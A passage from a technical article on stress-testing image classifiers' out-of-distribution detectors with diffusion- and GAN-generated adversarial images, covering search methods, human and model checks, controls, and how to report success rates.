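Lin and colleagues describe an untargeted loss for ordinary misclassification, which lowers the probability of the true class. Reusing this loss to test a detector would be a mistake. Suppose a picture of a cat starts with a probability of 0.95 for "cat", and the search ends with 0.01 for "cat", 0.97 for "dog" and 0.0025 for each of the other eight classes. The classifier is now wrong, but the detector correctly accepts a known input, so there is no false rejection.

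An unknown image belongs to none of the listed classes, so the tester would have to lower the probability of the classifier's first guess instead. If a cartoon face starts as "airplane" and ends with 0.01 for "airplane" and 0.33 each for "bird", "frog" and "ship", its MSP is 0.33 and the detector correctly rejects it. In both cases, the loss lowers the probability of the chosen class, but the detector makes no error.

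Chen and colleagues measured the first of these effects by changing each pixel value of known photographs by at most 1/255 of its range to make the classifier mislabel them. They then passed the altered images to an MSP detector that rejects 5% of unaltered known images. The detector rejected 10.75% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 but only 0.06% on CIFAR-100, which is less than the rate for unaltered images. When they kept the same pixel limit but used losses designed to make the detector reject known images and accept unknown ones, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.72 to 0.02 on CIFAR-100.

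## Choosing the generator and searching for the image

A tester who has a loss and a stopping rule still needs a generator, and has to decide which of its inputs the search will change. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the classifier, its preprocessing and the threshold. The threshold comes from real known images and stays the same throughout the test.
2. Choose a generator that can draw the subject. A GAN trained on the classifier's own classes draws known things, so it suits false rejections but is of little use for false acceptances. A GAN trained on something else, such as Hu and Pang's cartoon faces, has the opposite limitation. A text-to-image model can serve both directions, because the prompt can name almost anything.
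3. Choose a starting prompt and latent. For a false acceptance, the prompt names something outside the label set, and the detector must reject the first image. For a false rejection, the prompt names a known class, and the first image must get the right label and pass the detector.
4. Choose the variable to optimise, which can be the latent, the embedding of one word, the whole text embedding or the half-finished image.
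5. Run the search from many starting points, with a fixed limit on the number of steps.
6. Save every image on the way, together with its MSP. A search may cross the threshold at step 8 and ruin the picture by step 20.

Step 3 takes more work than it seems to, because some labels are ambiguous as prompts. *VENOM* gives "drake" and "black widow" as examples of ImageNet labels that cause problems for Stable Diffusion. "Drake", for instance, can mean a male duck or the singer. The study generated images for all 1,000 labels and kept only the 466 whose image a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Even with those labels, the classifier correctly classified only 72% of further unaltered images, compared with only 40% without the filtering. A tester who skips the check on the first image would attribute many errors to the search that were there before it began.

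Images of unknown subjects also need checking for known classes. A giraffe is a convenient unknown subject for an ImageNet classifier because none of the 1,000 classes is a giraffe. But zebra is a class, so a zebra in the background would make the picture a known input.

### SD-NAE as a worked case

Lin and colleagues keep the latent fixed and change the embedding of a single word. Suppose the prompt is "A high-quality image of a cat". The search begins with the ordinary token embedding e of "cat" and looks for a new embedding ê that minimises

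L(F(x), y) + λ · R(ê, e), with x = G(z; E(e₁, …, ê, …, e_M))

Here E is the text encoder, M is the number of tokens in the prompt, and ê replaces e. L is the loss on the classifier's output F(x), and y is the target class. The regulariser R measures how far ê has moved from e, and λ is the weight on R.

At each step, the gradient passes back through the classifier, the denoising steps and the text encoder to the embedding ê. The search adjusts only ê and keeps the other words and the latent fixed, so any change in the image comes from ê.

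The regulariser is meant to keep the picture a cat. Lin and colleagues suggest basing it on cosine similarity, but say that λ can often be zero when the search is short. They used Adam, a standard optimiser that usually moves each number by no more than the learning rate per step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 20 steps, no coordinate of ê should end up much more than 0.02 from where it began, but this doesn't guarantee that the picture keeps its content.

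A penalty on appearance can also hinder the search. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) argues that searches over a diffusion latent often end in a poor compromise when they optimize for appearance and attack success together. Its method first fine-tunes the generator for visual consistency, then searches for an image that fools the classifier.

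Lin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their generator, a small version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, made images of 128 by 128 pixels, which they enlarged to 224 by 224 for the classifier. Each image took 20 denoising steps with the DDIM sampler, and each search took 20 steps of the Adam optimizer.

Lin and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 random ImageNet classes and dropped every class on which the classifier scored below 90%. From the 25 that remained, they picked ten that people could recognise without doubt: broccoli, candle, forklift, fountain, gorilla, strawberry, hamster, jellyfish, lion and microphone. For each of the ten, they prepared 20 latents whose unmodified images the classifier labelled correctly, which made 200 searches. They counted a search as successful if it produced at least one image that they themselves judged still showed the intended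 subject but that the classifier labelled as something else.

The search succeeded in 87 of 200 runs (43.5%). The images it found include a candle that the classifier labels "matchstick" and a jellyfish that it labels "broom". The success rate was 20% when Lin and colleagues optimised the text embedding instead, and 10% when they optimised the latent.

They offer a hypothesis for the difference. The gradient may weaken on its way back to the latent through the many denoising steps. The text embedding mixes all the tokens, including those that only pad the prompt to a fixed length, so changes to it may be spread over parts that hardly affect the picture. Changing the embedding of the word "cat" directly affects the cat in the picture.

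The explanation for the text embedding is plausible, but the one for the latent is less convincing because small steps could also explain the result. The numbers in a latent typically have a magnitude of around 1, so if the latent search used the same learning rate of 0.001, it changed each number by only about 2% of that magnitude.

Other searches over a diffusion latent have done much better. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffAttack, which finds the latent that would reproduce a given photograph, then optimises it through the denoising process. In *VENOM*'s tests, DiffAttack fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.3% of photographs. The two rates are not directly comparable because the searches start from different points, but the 10% is not a good reason to rule out searching the latent.

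### What SD-NAE costs and what it leaves untested

One search took about a minute and used 22 GB of graphics memory, close to the limit of the 24 GB card for which Lin and colleagues chose such small images. At that speed, 200 searches take more than three hours. Much of the memory is probably used to compute the gradient, which requires keeping or recomputing the intermediate results of all 20 denoising steps. The first image that fooled the classifier appeared after 9.66 search steps on average, so stopping there would roughly halve the time for a successful search.

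For broccoli, 8 of the 100 images generated before searching and 24 of the 400 generated during the searches did not look natural. This hardly affected the success rate, because each search needed only one good image. Keeping only the last image of each search would have lost some of the successes.

All these results concern ordinary misclassification, because Lin and colleagues proposed the detector test but did not run it. Their published code searches for misclassified images of a class whose number the user supplies. To test a detector, a tester would have to change the loss and the stopping rule. Searching for false acceptances would also require changing the subject of the images, because an unknown thing has no class number.

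The 43.5% gives some information about false rejections. At the point where the top label changes from "lion" to something else, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can exceed 0.5, and a detector with a threshold of 0.9 would reject the image. The search moves in jumps and may skip the tie, but a tester can generate images from points between the embeddings just before and just after the label changes. If both end images show a lion, the images in between probably do too.

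This shortcut is not reliable at a threshold of 0.38, because a tie between two classes may not cause a rejection. The misclassification rate also does not help predict false acceptances, because that search starts from a giraffe instead of a lion and has to raise the classifier's confidence.

### Searching the latent of a GAN

The idea of searching a generator for natural-looking errors is older than Stable Diffusion. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator takes a class label along with the latent. An auxiliary classifier, trained together with the generator, predicts the class of each image. Their loss for an image x, generated from the latent z, has three terms:

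−ln f(t | x) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · ln c(s | x)

The f term is the one-hot loss, where f(t | x) is the probability that the attacked classifier gives to the wrong class t. The λ₁ term penalizes any of the m numbers in the latent that moves more than ε from its starting value zᵢ⁰. Song and colleagues included it mainly to keep the images varied, since without it all searches for one class might converge to the same image. The λ₂ term favors images that the auxiliary classifier assigns to the intended class s, in the hope that this classifier makes different mistakes from the attacked one.

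Searching for a false rejection only requires replacing the term with f, but searching for a false acceptance would require training both the generator and the auxiliary classifier on the unknown subject, because c has to recognise it.

Song and colleagues tested the search on classifiers with defences against pixel perturbation. One classifier of handwritten digits came with a proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. They generated 1,000 images of each digit, and the classifier got all of them wrong, while human raters agreed that 88.8% showed the intended digit. The proof remains valid because it only covers images close to existing ones. The search also succeeded at least 84% of the time against classifiers trained on perturbed images of digits, house numbers and faces.

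The same loss worked less well on more varied pictures. When Lin and colleagues applied it to BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, with their ten classes and 20 latents per class, their best success rate was 14%. Some images hardly changed, and others became nonsense.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, reported 96.8% for a BigGAN search against a ResNet-50. Much of the gap probably arises because Dai and colleagues judged each picture only by the classifier's label, whereas Lin and colleagues also required it to show its original subject. Dai and colleagues warn that GAN searches often turn the picture into a real example of the target class.

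GANs generate an image in one pass instead of 20 or more, and their latents are comparatively short lists of numbers, which makes them easier to search without gradients. They make most sense for narrow subjects such as digits or faces, which they generate well.

### Steering the image while it forms

SD-NAE waits for a finished image before it changes anything. Dai and colleagues instead intervene during the denoising. After each step, they push the half-finished image xₜ₋₁ towards a target class a:

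x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + s · σₜ² · ∇ ln f(a | xₜ₋₁)

The gradient is the direction in which to change the image to make class a more likely, s sets the strength, and σₜ² is the variance of the noise at step t. When the image is finished, the method also uses the classifier's gradient on it to adjust the starting noise, then generates the image again. On ImageNet, Dai and colleagues repeated this for five rounds and reached 99.8% against a ResNet-50, again counting only the classifier's labels.

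The gradient doesn't have to pass back through the denoising steps, which should save a lot of memory. But Dai and colleagues found that steering has little effect in the early steps, when the images are mostly noise and the classifier can't interpret them.

To find false acceptances, the tester can use the formula unchanged, because ln f(a | x) is the one-hot loss with its sign reversed. Only the subject of the image has to change. The diffusion model that Dai and colleagues used on ImageNet takes class labels, so generating a giraffe would require a text-to-image model. To find false rejections, the tester would follow the gradient that lowers the uniform loss. This may be harder, because Dai and colleagues found that steering worked better with a specific target class, and a uniform distribution has none.

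*AdvDiffuser*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, perturbs the pixels slightly after each denoising step. The perturbation is kept smaller than the noise at that step, so later denoising tends to remove its visible traces while the image still fools the classifier. In a test on generated faces, this method succeeded 99.1% of the time and took 12.8 seconds per image, compared with 91.1% and 23.6 seconds for the AC-GAN search on the same classifier.

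The method can also start from a photograph and protect the main object with a mask, so that most changes fall on the background. This is useful for finding false rejections, where the known object has to remain in the image. It is harder to use for false acceptances because the mask is based on the regions that the attacked classifier relies on for the correct class, and an unknown object has no correct class. Changes to the background could also add an object from a known class.

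*VENOM* compares these methods on the same Stable Diffusion model and adds a new one, which also steers the image during denoising. The new method turns the steering off as soon as the image fools the classifier and turns it on again if further denoising undoes the effect. It also averages the gradient over past steps to avoid sudden changes. The table shows how often images made against a ResNet-50 fooled that classifier and two others.

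| Method | ResNet-50 (attacked) | Inception-v3 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE | 55.2% | 57.3% | 50.9% |
| AdvDiff | 98.8% | 60.7% | 42.5% |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.4% | 41.1% | 33.1% |
| VENOM | 99.2% | 50.4% | 35.0% |

SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser unexpectedly fooled Inception-v3 more often than the classifier their images were optimised against. *VENOM* attributes this to invalid images, which made up nearly half of those the two methods produced. Any classifier will give the "wrong" label to an image that no longer shows its subject.

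The starting images are also a problem, because the ResNet-50 mislabelled 28% of them before any search. If any wrong label counted as a success, these would all count, and AdvDiffuser's 31.4% is hardly higher. Its poor result may also be partly due to the change of generator, since Chen, Gao and colleagues had used different diffusion models.

Based on this comparison, AdvDiff and VENOM are the better choices for a tester with access to gradients. Of the two, VENOM produced images closer to the unaltered ones, and its switch is easy to adapt to a detector. The tester would turn the steering off when the MSP crosses the threshold, and back on if it crosses back. SD-NAE is simpler, since it changes only an input to the generator and works with any sampler that lets gradients through.

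### Fewer steps and newer generators

Lin and colleagues expect large savings from generators that need only one to four denoising steps, such as SD-Turbo. *Adversarial Concept Distillation for One-Step Diffusion Personalization* (2025), a study of teaching such generators to draw a particular subject, reports timings for SD-Turbo with an existing method. An image took 1.57 seconds with 25 steps, 0.54 with four and 0.22 with one.

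The pictures also resembled the subject less, with one similarity score falling from 0.34 at 25 steps to 0.24 at four and 0.10 at one. The study did not test an attack, and a gradient search would take longer than generation alone. Still, four steps look like a better starting point than one, because the pictures need to be recognizable.

Newer generators also make larger images. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) lists several few-step models that generate 1,024-pixel images, including FLUX-Schnell, SD3.5-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning. An image of that size has 64 times as many pixels as one from the SD-NAE experiment, which would offset some of the computation saved by using fewer steps.

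Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAIGen*, save time by intervening in only a few denoising steps, and claim to be ten times faster than earlier diffusion attacks. On a set of face images with 100 denoising steps, perturbing six steps fooled the classifier 99.7% of the time. Perturbing three succeeded 77.8% of the time, and perturbing one succeeded 37.8% of the time, even with twice the limit on the size of the change. But the resulting images stay very close to an original, so the method is more like pixel perturbation than a search for new pictures, and would reveal less about how a detector handles natural variation.

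### Searching without gradients

A tester of someone else's system may be able to submit images and see the results, but not compute gradients. The tester can instead run the search against a stand-in classifier and hope that the images also fool the real one. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) combined steering with repeated adjustments to the starting noise and fooled a ResNet-50 97.6% of the time. The same images fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. Song and colleagues checked that their digits were valid before passing them to other classifiers, the most vulnerable of which misclassified 22.9%.

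These rates only measure wrong labels. To cause a false acceptance, a transferred image must also reach the threshold of a detector that the search did not use. Continuing the search well past the stand-in's threshold helps, as long as the image still shows what it is meant to show.

The tester can instead query the real system. They make a small random change to the latent, generate an image, submit it and keep the change if the score improves. Hu and Pang's gradient-free searches used a GAN, and Roy and colleagues mention Latent-HSJA as another black-box attack that uses one.

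The number of queries can be a serious obstacle with a diffusion model. Gupta and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 queries for changing individual pixels. Generating that many images would take about three hours at 0.22 seconds each and almost 22 hours at 1.57 seconds. A search over a generator's inputs may need far fewer queries, but it could still be impractical if the system limits or charges for them.

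A system that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" is harder still to test, because its output doesn't show small improvements. To find a false acceptance, the tester can instead start with a picture of a zebra that the detector accepts and gradually change it towards a giraffe, keeping each change only if the detector still accepts the image.

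## Checking that a failure is real

The detector may be correct even when a score crosses the threshold, because the search also changes the picture, and the new picture may be one that the detector should accept or reject. The one-hot loss for "zebra" falls whenever the classifier assigns a higher probability to "zebra", and drawing a zebra is an obvious way to achieve that. The uniform loss falls whenever evidence for a single class disappears, for example when a strawberry turns into a red smear.

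*Intriguing Properties of Text-guided Diffusion Models* (Liu, 2023) uses this kind of search for the opposite purpose, to find cases where the generator draws the wrong thing. It searches prompts and latents under the guidance of image classifiers. The classifiers' scores alone can't show whether the generator or the classifier is at fault, so somebody has to look at the picture.

How often the content changes depends on the subject. Song and colleagues ran the same search for every digit against one of their certified classifiers, which misread all the resulting images. Human raters saw the intended digit in 96.8% of the 8s but only 48.3% of the 1s. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a small change can probably turn it into something else.

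### One case in each direction

Suppose an ImageNet detector has a threshold of 0.38, and a tester starts from the prompt "a photo of a giraffe". (The numbers in both cases are invented.) The first image has an MSP of 0.17, with "gazelle" as the top class, so the detector rejects it. The tester confirms that it shows a giraffe and nothing from the 1,000 classes, then starts raising the probability of "gazelle". The MSP reaches 0.43 at step 7 and 0.88 at step 20.

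Five people who don't know the classifier's output look at both images. All five see a giraffe in the image from step 7. By step 20 the neck has shrunk and the spots have faded, and four of the five see a gazelle. The step-7 image is a false acceptance, so the run counts as a success. The step-20 image is a known input that the detector correctly accepts, but a tester who looked only at the scores would have presented it as the more serious failure.

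To look for a false rejection, the tester starts from a picture of a strawberry with an MSP of 0.96 and minimises the uniform loss. At step 9 the MSP is 0.52 and all five raters see a strawberry, but the detector still accepts the image, so there is no error yet. At step 14 the MSP drops to 0.36 and the detector rejects the image, but four raters now choose "neither" because they see only red texture. The run therefore produced no false rejection, but the tester can try other latents, or embeddings between those of steps 13 and 14.

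Whether a failure is real depends on what the final image shows, which may differ from the prompt. If the giraffe had turned into an okapi, which is not an ImageNet class either, accepting it would still be an error. Lin and colleagues note that the same holds for ordinary misclassification, where an image that no longer shows broccoli is still a valid error if the classifier's label is wrong. But they counted only images that kept their subject, so they describe their success rate as a lower bound.

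### Limiting how far the search can go

Penalizing distance from the original embedding is the safeguard that takes the least work, but it limits only the change in the embedding, and a small change there can still produce a large change in the picture. In the searches of Lin and colleagues, the embedding shifted by about 0.02 per coordinate. Whether that is small also depends on the size of the original coordinates, so a tester should report the shift as a fraction of the embedding's length. A penalty based on cosine similarity also misses any increase in the embedding's length that leaves its direction unchanged.

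Using few steps helps for a similar reason. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, trained a GAN with one loss for making realistic digits and another for fooling a classifier. When they trained the GAN from scratch, the gradients of the two losses came to point in nearly opposite directions. The conflict was much weaker when they started with a GAN that could already generate digits.

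Stronger steering causes the same problem in diffusion models. *NatADiff* (2025), which steers a diffusion model towards the boundary between two classes, kept its guidance weak because stronger guidance sometimes put the target class into the picture. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) adapted that method and checked 600 pairs of images, with one image in each pair made with the attack and the other without it. The intended subject appeared in both images in 409 pairs, but in only 306 pairs under stronger guidance.

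However, a search that is too short or weak can miss real failures, as the repeated fooling-image experiments showed. It is better to allow many steps and have people judge the earliest saved images that cross the threshold.

### Asking people what they see

Song and colleagues showed each image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and took the majority vote. The workers chose between the ten digits and an "N/A" button for images that were not legitimate or did not fit any class. To test the set-up, they also had workers label real digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct.

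The "neither" option matters even more for a detector, because without it every unknown image would receive a known label. The raters also have to consider the whole picture, including the background. They can check a list of ten classes, but they can't be expected to remember a thousand. When Bitterwolf and colleagues checked photographs for ImageNet classes, they displayed a Vision Transformer's top five predictions beside each one as a reminder. This is practical, but it also shows the rater the model's output. A fairer list would mix the target class with similar and random classes in random order.

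Some cases need expertise that crowd workers can't be expected to have. Bitterwolf and colleagues count the northern elephant seal as unknown because it differs from sea lions, a known class, for example in lacking their ears. They count the Sumatran orangutan as known because the class description includes the general word "orangutan", even though the scientific name beside it covers only the Bornean species. The tester should write down the rules before the search and send close cases to an expert who hasn't seen the scores.

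Lin and colleagues judged their own images, so the raters knew what the search was for. They picked ten classes that are easy to recognise, which probably limited the bias. But when an image looks halfway between a giraffe and a gazelle, a rater's hope for a success could easily change the rating.

Human answers need a baseline too. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023) asked 82 people whether pictures contained a given object. Only 65% of the answers for real images of stop signs were "yes", compared with 56% for images generated from the plain prompt "stop sign". When the prompt changed the text on the sign, the figure was 7%. Without the first two figures, a reader would compare the 7% with 100% and overestimate the effect of the changed text.

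Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set out a procedure for such studies. Participants take a colour-blindness test and a comprehension check, the task description does not hint at the expected answer, and the researchers choose the sample size in advance. Fazlija and colleagues found that earlier studies typically omitted at least one of these precautions.

Their own study asked 346 participants whether images looked modified, and none of the six attacks tested produced images that passed as unmodified. This result is relevant to whether a generated image is natural, but it doesn't establish what the image shows. An obviously retouched image of a giraffe still shows a giraffe, and accepting a flawless image of a gazelle is not a false acceptance if gazelle is a known class.

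### Asking another model

Checking images with a second recognition model is much cheaper than paying human raters. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* used SAM3, a model that finds a named object in an image, and Song and colleagues built an auxiliary classifier into their loss. But *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that the auxiliary classifier's agreement doesn't guarantee that an image looks realistic to people.

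A more serious problem is that different models can make the same mistake. Sato and colleagues trained four classifiers of different designs on the same photographs, then generated "stop signs" with prompts that changed the shape, colour, text and pattern. The classifiers labelled an average of 78% of the images from one generator, DeepFloyd IF, as stop signs, and even the most resistant classifier labelled 52% that way. People shown a sample of such images saw a stop sign only 8% of the time. Checking these images with all four classifiers would therefore have been little better than checking them with one.

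Errors that the two models share make the detector look better than it is. The tester will discard a real false acceptance if the second model also mistakes a giraffe for a gazelle, and a real false rejection if it also fails to see a strawberry. Errors that the models don't share can make the detector look worse than it is, for example when the second model misses a gazelle that is really there.

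Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that automatically filtering difficult unknown images is circular, because it requires a detector that already solves the problem the images are meant to test. This seems right for the final decision about an image. A second model is still useful for sorting thousands of images, as long as people check a random sample of those it discards and every image counted as a failure.

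### Known objects in ordinary test sets

Collections of real photographs have the same problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used as unknowns for ImageNet. They ignored unclear images and counted those containing an object from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Test set | Share of images with a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
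| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from categories that overlap with a known class, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others contain a known object by accident. Photographs of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" category in Textures contains zebras.

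When an image labelled unknown contains a known object, a detector is right to accept it, but the test counts the acceptance as an error. For one strong detector on Species, more than 85% of the supposed false acceptances contained known objects. Removing such images cut the measured error rate by more than half in some cases. The contamination also penalises better classifiers, because they are more likely to recognise a known object in the background.

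This affects the earlier result that the MSP accepts 74% of SSB-hard images. If 41.6% of the images are known and the detector correctly accepts 95% of those, they account for about 40 of the 74 percentage points. The acceptance rate for the truly unknown images would then be about 59%, which is still high.

Selecting images for high confidence increases the proportion of supposed unknowns that contain a known object. If 50 of 1,000 supposed unknowns contain one, and the detector accepts 95% of those 50 and 10% of the rest, it accepts about 48 images with a known object and 95 without. The proportion rises from 5% of the collection to about a third of the accepted images. ImageNet-O was selected in roughly this way, by keeping images on which a ResNet-50 was confident. A search that maximises confidence applies the same kind of selection much more strongly.

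Bitterwolf and colleagues responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 unknown classes, and checked each image by hand. *COSTARR* (2025), which proposes a detector, left test sets with more than 20% contamination out of its main results. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different leak, in which a class labelled unknown remains in the data used to fit the detector. This can invert the scores, making the supposed unknowns look more familiar than they should.

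### Controls

The most useful control is a set of unoptimised images from the same generator, with the same prompts and settings. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, SAM3 failed to find the subject in 183 of the 600 attacked images. For 149 of these, the counterpart made without the attack also lacked the subject, so the search can account for at most 34 of the failures. Dunn and colleagues ran a similar control with their digits. When the classifier appeared to misclassify an image from an ordinary GAN, raters saw the intended digit only 66% of the time, so about a third of these apparent errors came from the generator. After they trained the GAN to fool the classifier, raters saw the intended digit in 80% of the apparent errors.

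A search also tries many images, so it should be compared with the same number of unoptimised images. If 5% of ordinary giraffe pictures pass the detector, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A 20-step search that succeeds in 60% of runs would then be no better than drawing 20 random pictures and keeping the one with the highest confidence. The detector would still have a real weakness, but optimising the loss would not have helped to find it.

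The style of generated images can change the detector's scores by itself. Sato and colleagues' four classifiers correctly classified 100% of plain generated stop signs from DALL-E 2 and 99% from DeepFloyd IF, but only 69% from Stable Diffusion 2. With Stable Diffusion 2, many false rejections might therefore have nothing to do with the search. Comparing rejection rates for unoptimised generated pictures of known things and for real photographs shows the size of this effect. If the detector rejects 20% of the generated pictures and 5% of the photographs, the 15-point difference comes from the generator.

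Enlarging images blurs fine detail, so it needs its own control. Lin and colleagues enlarged images from 128 to 224 pixels. A tester who does this should shrink real photographs to 128 pixels, enlarge them again, and measure how many the detector rejects. File formats can also affect the result. When Bitterwolf and colleagues made synthetic test images, such as plain black or white ones, they copied the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet photographs.

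Another control is to fix the threshold on real images before the test. Setting it on generated images would make 95% of them pass by construction, which would hide the effect of synthetic style. If the tester chose it after the test, a slightly lower threshold could turn narrowly rejected unknown inputs into false acceptances.

The real images need some checking too. Rozumnyi and colleagues found their 655 mislabelled unknowns among the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The usual threshold rejects 5% of that set, or 2,500 images. If the rejected images included all 655 unknowns, the detector would reject only 3.7% of the truly known images. The actual effect is probably much smaller, since even good detectors accept most of the 655.

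### Reporting a rate

A success rate needs its denominator and an interval. If k of n runs succeed and p = k/n, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the 87 successes in 200 runs of Lin and colleagues, this gives 37% to 50%. For 10 successes in 10 runs, the lower limit is n/(n + z²), or 72%, so a perfect record on ten images is compatible with a search that fails more than a quarter of the time. Zero successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%.

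The formula assumes independent runs. The 200 runs used ten classes with 20 latents each, and runs on the same class probably tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same class (an invented value), the 200 runs carry about as much information as 42 independent ones (200 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)), and the interval widens to roughly 30% to 58%. Because Lin and colleagues picked the ten classes by hand, neither interval applies to ImageNet as a whole. More classes with fewer latents each would be a better use of the same computing time.

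Human verdicts belong in the count. A report on false acceptances might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Started | 200 |
| First image unknown and correctly rejected | 180 |
| Accepted at some step | 120 |
| At least one accepted image still unknown, according to raters | 78 |
| All accepted images had become known | 30 |
| Raters could not agree | 12 |

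The success rate is 78 out of 180, or 43%, with an interval of 36% to 51%. Counting the unclear runs as successes would raise it to 50%, and the report should give both figures. Without the raters, the tester would have claimed 67%. False rejections need a separate table, because averaging them with false acceptances could hide a high rate of one or the other.

### Why the AUROC misleads on selected images

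The AUROC compares random known images with random unknown ones. Images that a search has pushed across a threshold are not random, and their scores depend on when the search stopped.

The invented list of 20 known and five unknown images from the beginning shows how misleading this can be. With a threshold of 0.62, the detector accepted two of the five unknown images, and the AUROC was 0.85. Suppose a tester replaces those five with generated images of unknown things that all score below 0.40, which gives an AUROC of 1. A search then raises each new image's score to 0.65 and stops. The detector now accepts all five, but 18 of the 20 known images score above 0.65, so the AUROC is still 0.90, higher than the 0.85 for the original unknown images. If the search continues until all five score 0.995, the AUROC drops to 0, although the detector accepts the same number of images.

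Keeping only the successful runs adds another distortion because it leaves out the images that the detector handled correctly. An AUROC from generated images isn't comparable to one from ordinary photographs. It can still help compare two detectors if both are tested with the same starting images and number of steps, every search runs to the end, and the failed runs are included. Even then, the share of runs with a confirmed failure at the fixed threshold is easier to interpret.

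## What the tests found in each direction

Most of the direct evidence concerns false acceptance. Hu and Pang searched for generated faces with and without a detector in place.

### Faces accepted as airplanes and traffic signs

The researchers trained two StyleGANs, a type of GAN known for realistic faces, one on 70,000 photographs of people and the other on about 350,000 cartoon faces. The classifiers were a WideResNet and a DenseNet, two common designs, trained on either CIFAR-10 or 43 types of German traffic sign. Neither set of classes includes faces, so every generated face is an unknown input.

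Hu and Pang ran ten searches per class, or 100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 430 for a sign classifier. The white-box version used the classifier's gradients and was limited to 5,000 steps per search. The black-box version used only the classifier's outputs, with a limit of 25,000 queries per search.

With no detection threshold applied, the white-box search got a face classified as the chosen class in 97% to 100% of runs, and the black-box search did so in 62% to 97%. These figures therefore don't measure the MSP detector.

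Hu and Pang then added three defences. ODIN, a refinement of the MSP, needs no retraining. For the WideResNet, they used a version that only divides the logits by 1,000 before taking the highest probability. Outlier exposure retrains the classifier to give low confidence on a large set of example unknowns, then applies the MSP. ATOM trains on the most confusing example unknowns, with their pixels altered, and adds a class for them. Each defence's threshold accepted 95% of known images. A face counted only if it passed the detector and was classified in the chosen class. The table gives the results for the WideResNet.

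| Detector and known classes | Ordinary unknown images accepted | White-box, real faces | White-box, cartoon faces | Black-box, real faces | Black-box, cartoon faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, CIFAR-10 | 55% | 96% | 87% | 45% | 59% |
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | 0.11% | 44% | 13% | 35% | 63% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 0.014% | 86% | 56% | 23% | 34% |
| ODIN, traffic signs | 8.5% | 94% | 75% | 37% | 31% |
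| Outlier exposure, traffic signs | 0.002% | 73% | 42% | 7% | 6% |
| ATOM, traffic signs | 0.016% | 59% | 55% | 1% | 1% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure accepted about one in 900 ordinary unknown images, but 44 of 100 white-box searches with real faces produced an image it accepted. The Wilson interval for that rate is 35% to 54%, so the small sample can't explain the difference.

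The 44% probably understates false acceptance because of the chosen class. The black-box search succeeded in 35% of runs on average, but in all ten runs for the easiest class, which is the one to target if any false acceptance will do. However, ten runs is a small sample, and picking the best of ten classes after seeing the results inflates the apparent success rate.

Hu and Pang also compared their searches with pixel attacks, which changed pictures of faces by at most 8/255 of the pixel range. When both methods could use gradients, the best pixel attacks did about as well as the GAN search. Without gradients, on an undefended traffic-sign classifier, four pixel attacks succeeded in at most 27% of runs, while the GAN search succeeded in 89% to 92%. A GAN search can move to a completely different face, whereas a pixel attack has to stay close to the one it started with.

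### How much the search contributed

Hu and Pang don't report how often 5,000 faces drawn at random would have succeeded, but the ordinary acceptance rates allow a rough estimate. Suppose the detector with outlier exposure accepts 0.11% of random faces, spread evenly over the ten classes. One random face then has a 0.011% chance of being accepted in the chosen class, and the chance that at least one of 5,000 succeeds is

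1 − (1 − 0.00011)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 42%

This is almost the same as the 44% from the white-box search. By the same arithmetic, a search of 25,000 random faces would succeed 94% of the time, far more often than the black-box search did with the same number of queries.

The estimate depends on doubtful assumptions. Hu and Pang don't name the unknown images behind the 0.11%, and the detector may accept generated faces more or less often than it accepts those images. If the accepted faces fell into only a few classes, the average over all classes would be lower. Still, the contrast between 0.11% and 44% doesn't by itself show that following the gradient achieved much on this classifier.

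The other rows are better evidence for the search. With outlier exposure on traffic signs, 5,000 random draws would succeed about 0.2% of the time, compared with 73% for the white-box search. For ATOM on CIFAR-10, the figures are 7% and 86%. ODIN, by contrast, accepts so many ordinary unknown images that random draws would almost always succeed.

Hu and Pang report no human ratings of the final images. The lack of ratings matters less than it would with a text-to-image model, because a GAN trained only on faces is unlikely to generate a recognisable airplane. It may generate something that no longer looks like a face, but that would still be an unknown input.

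### When the search without gradients did better

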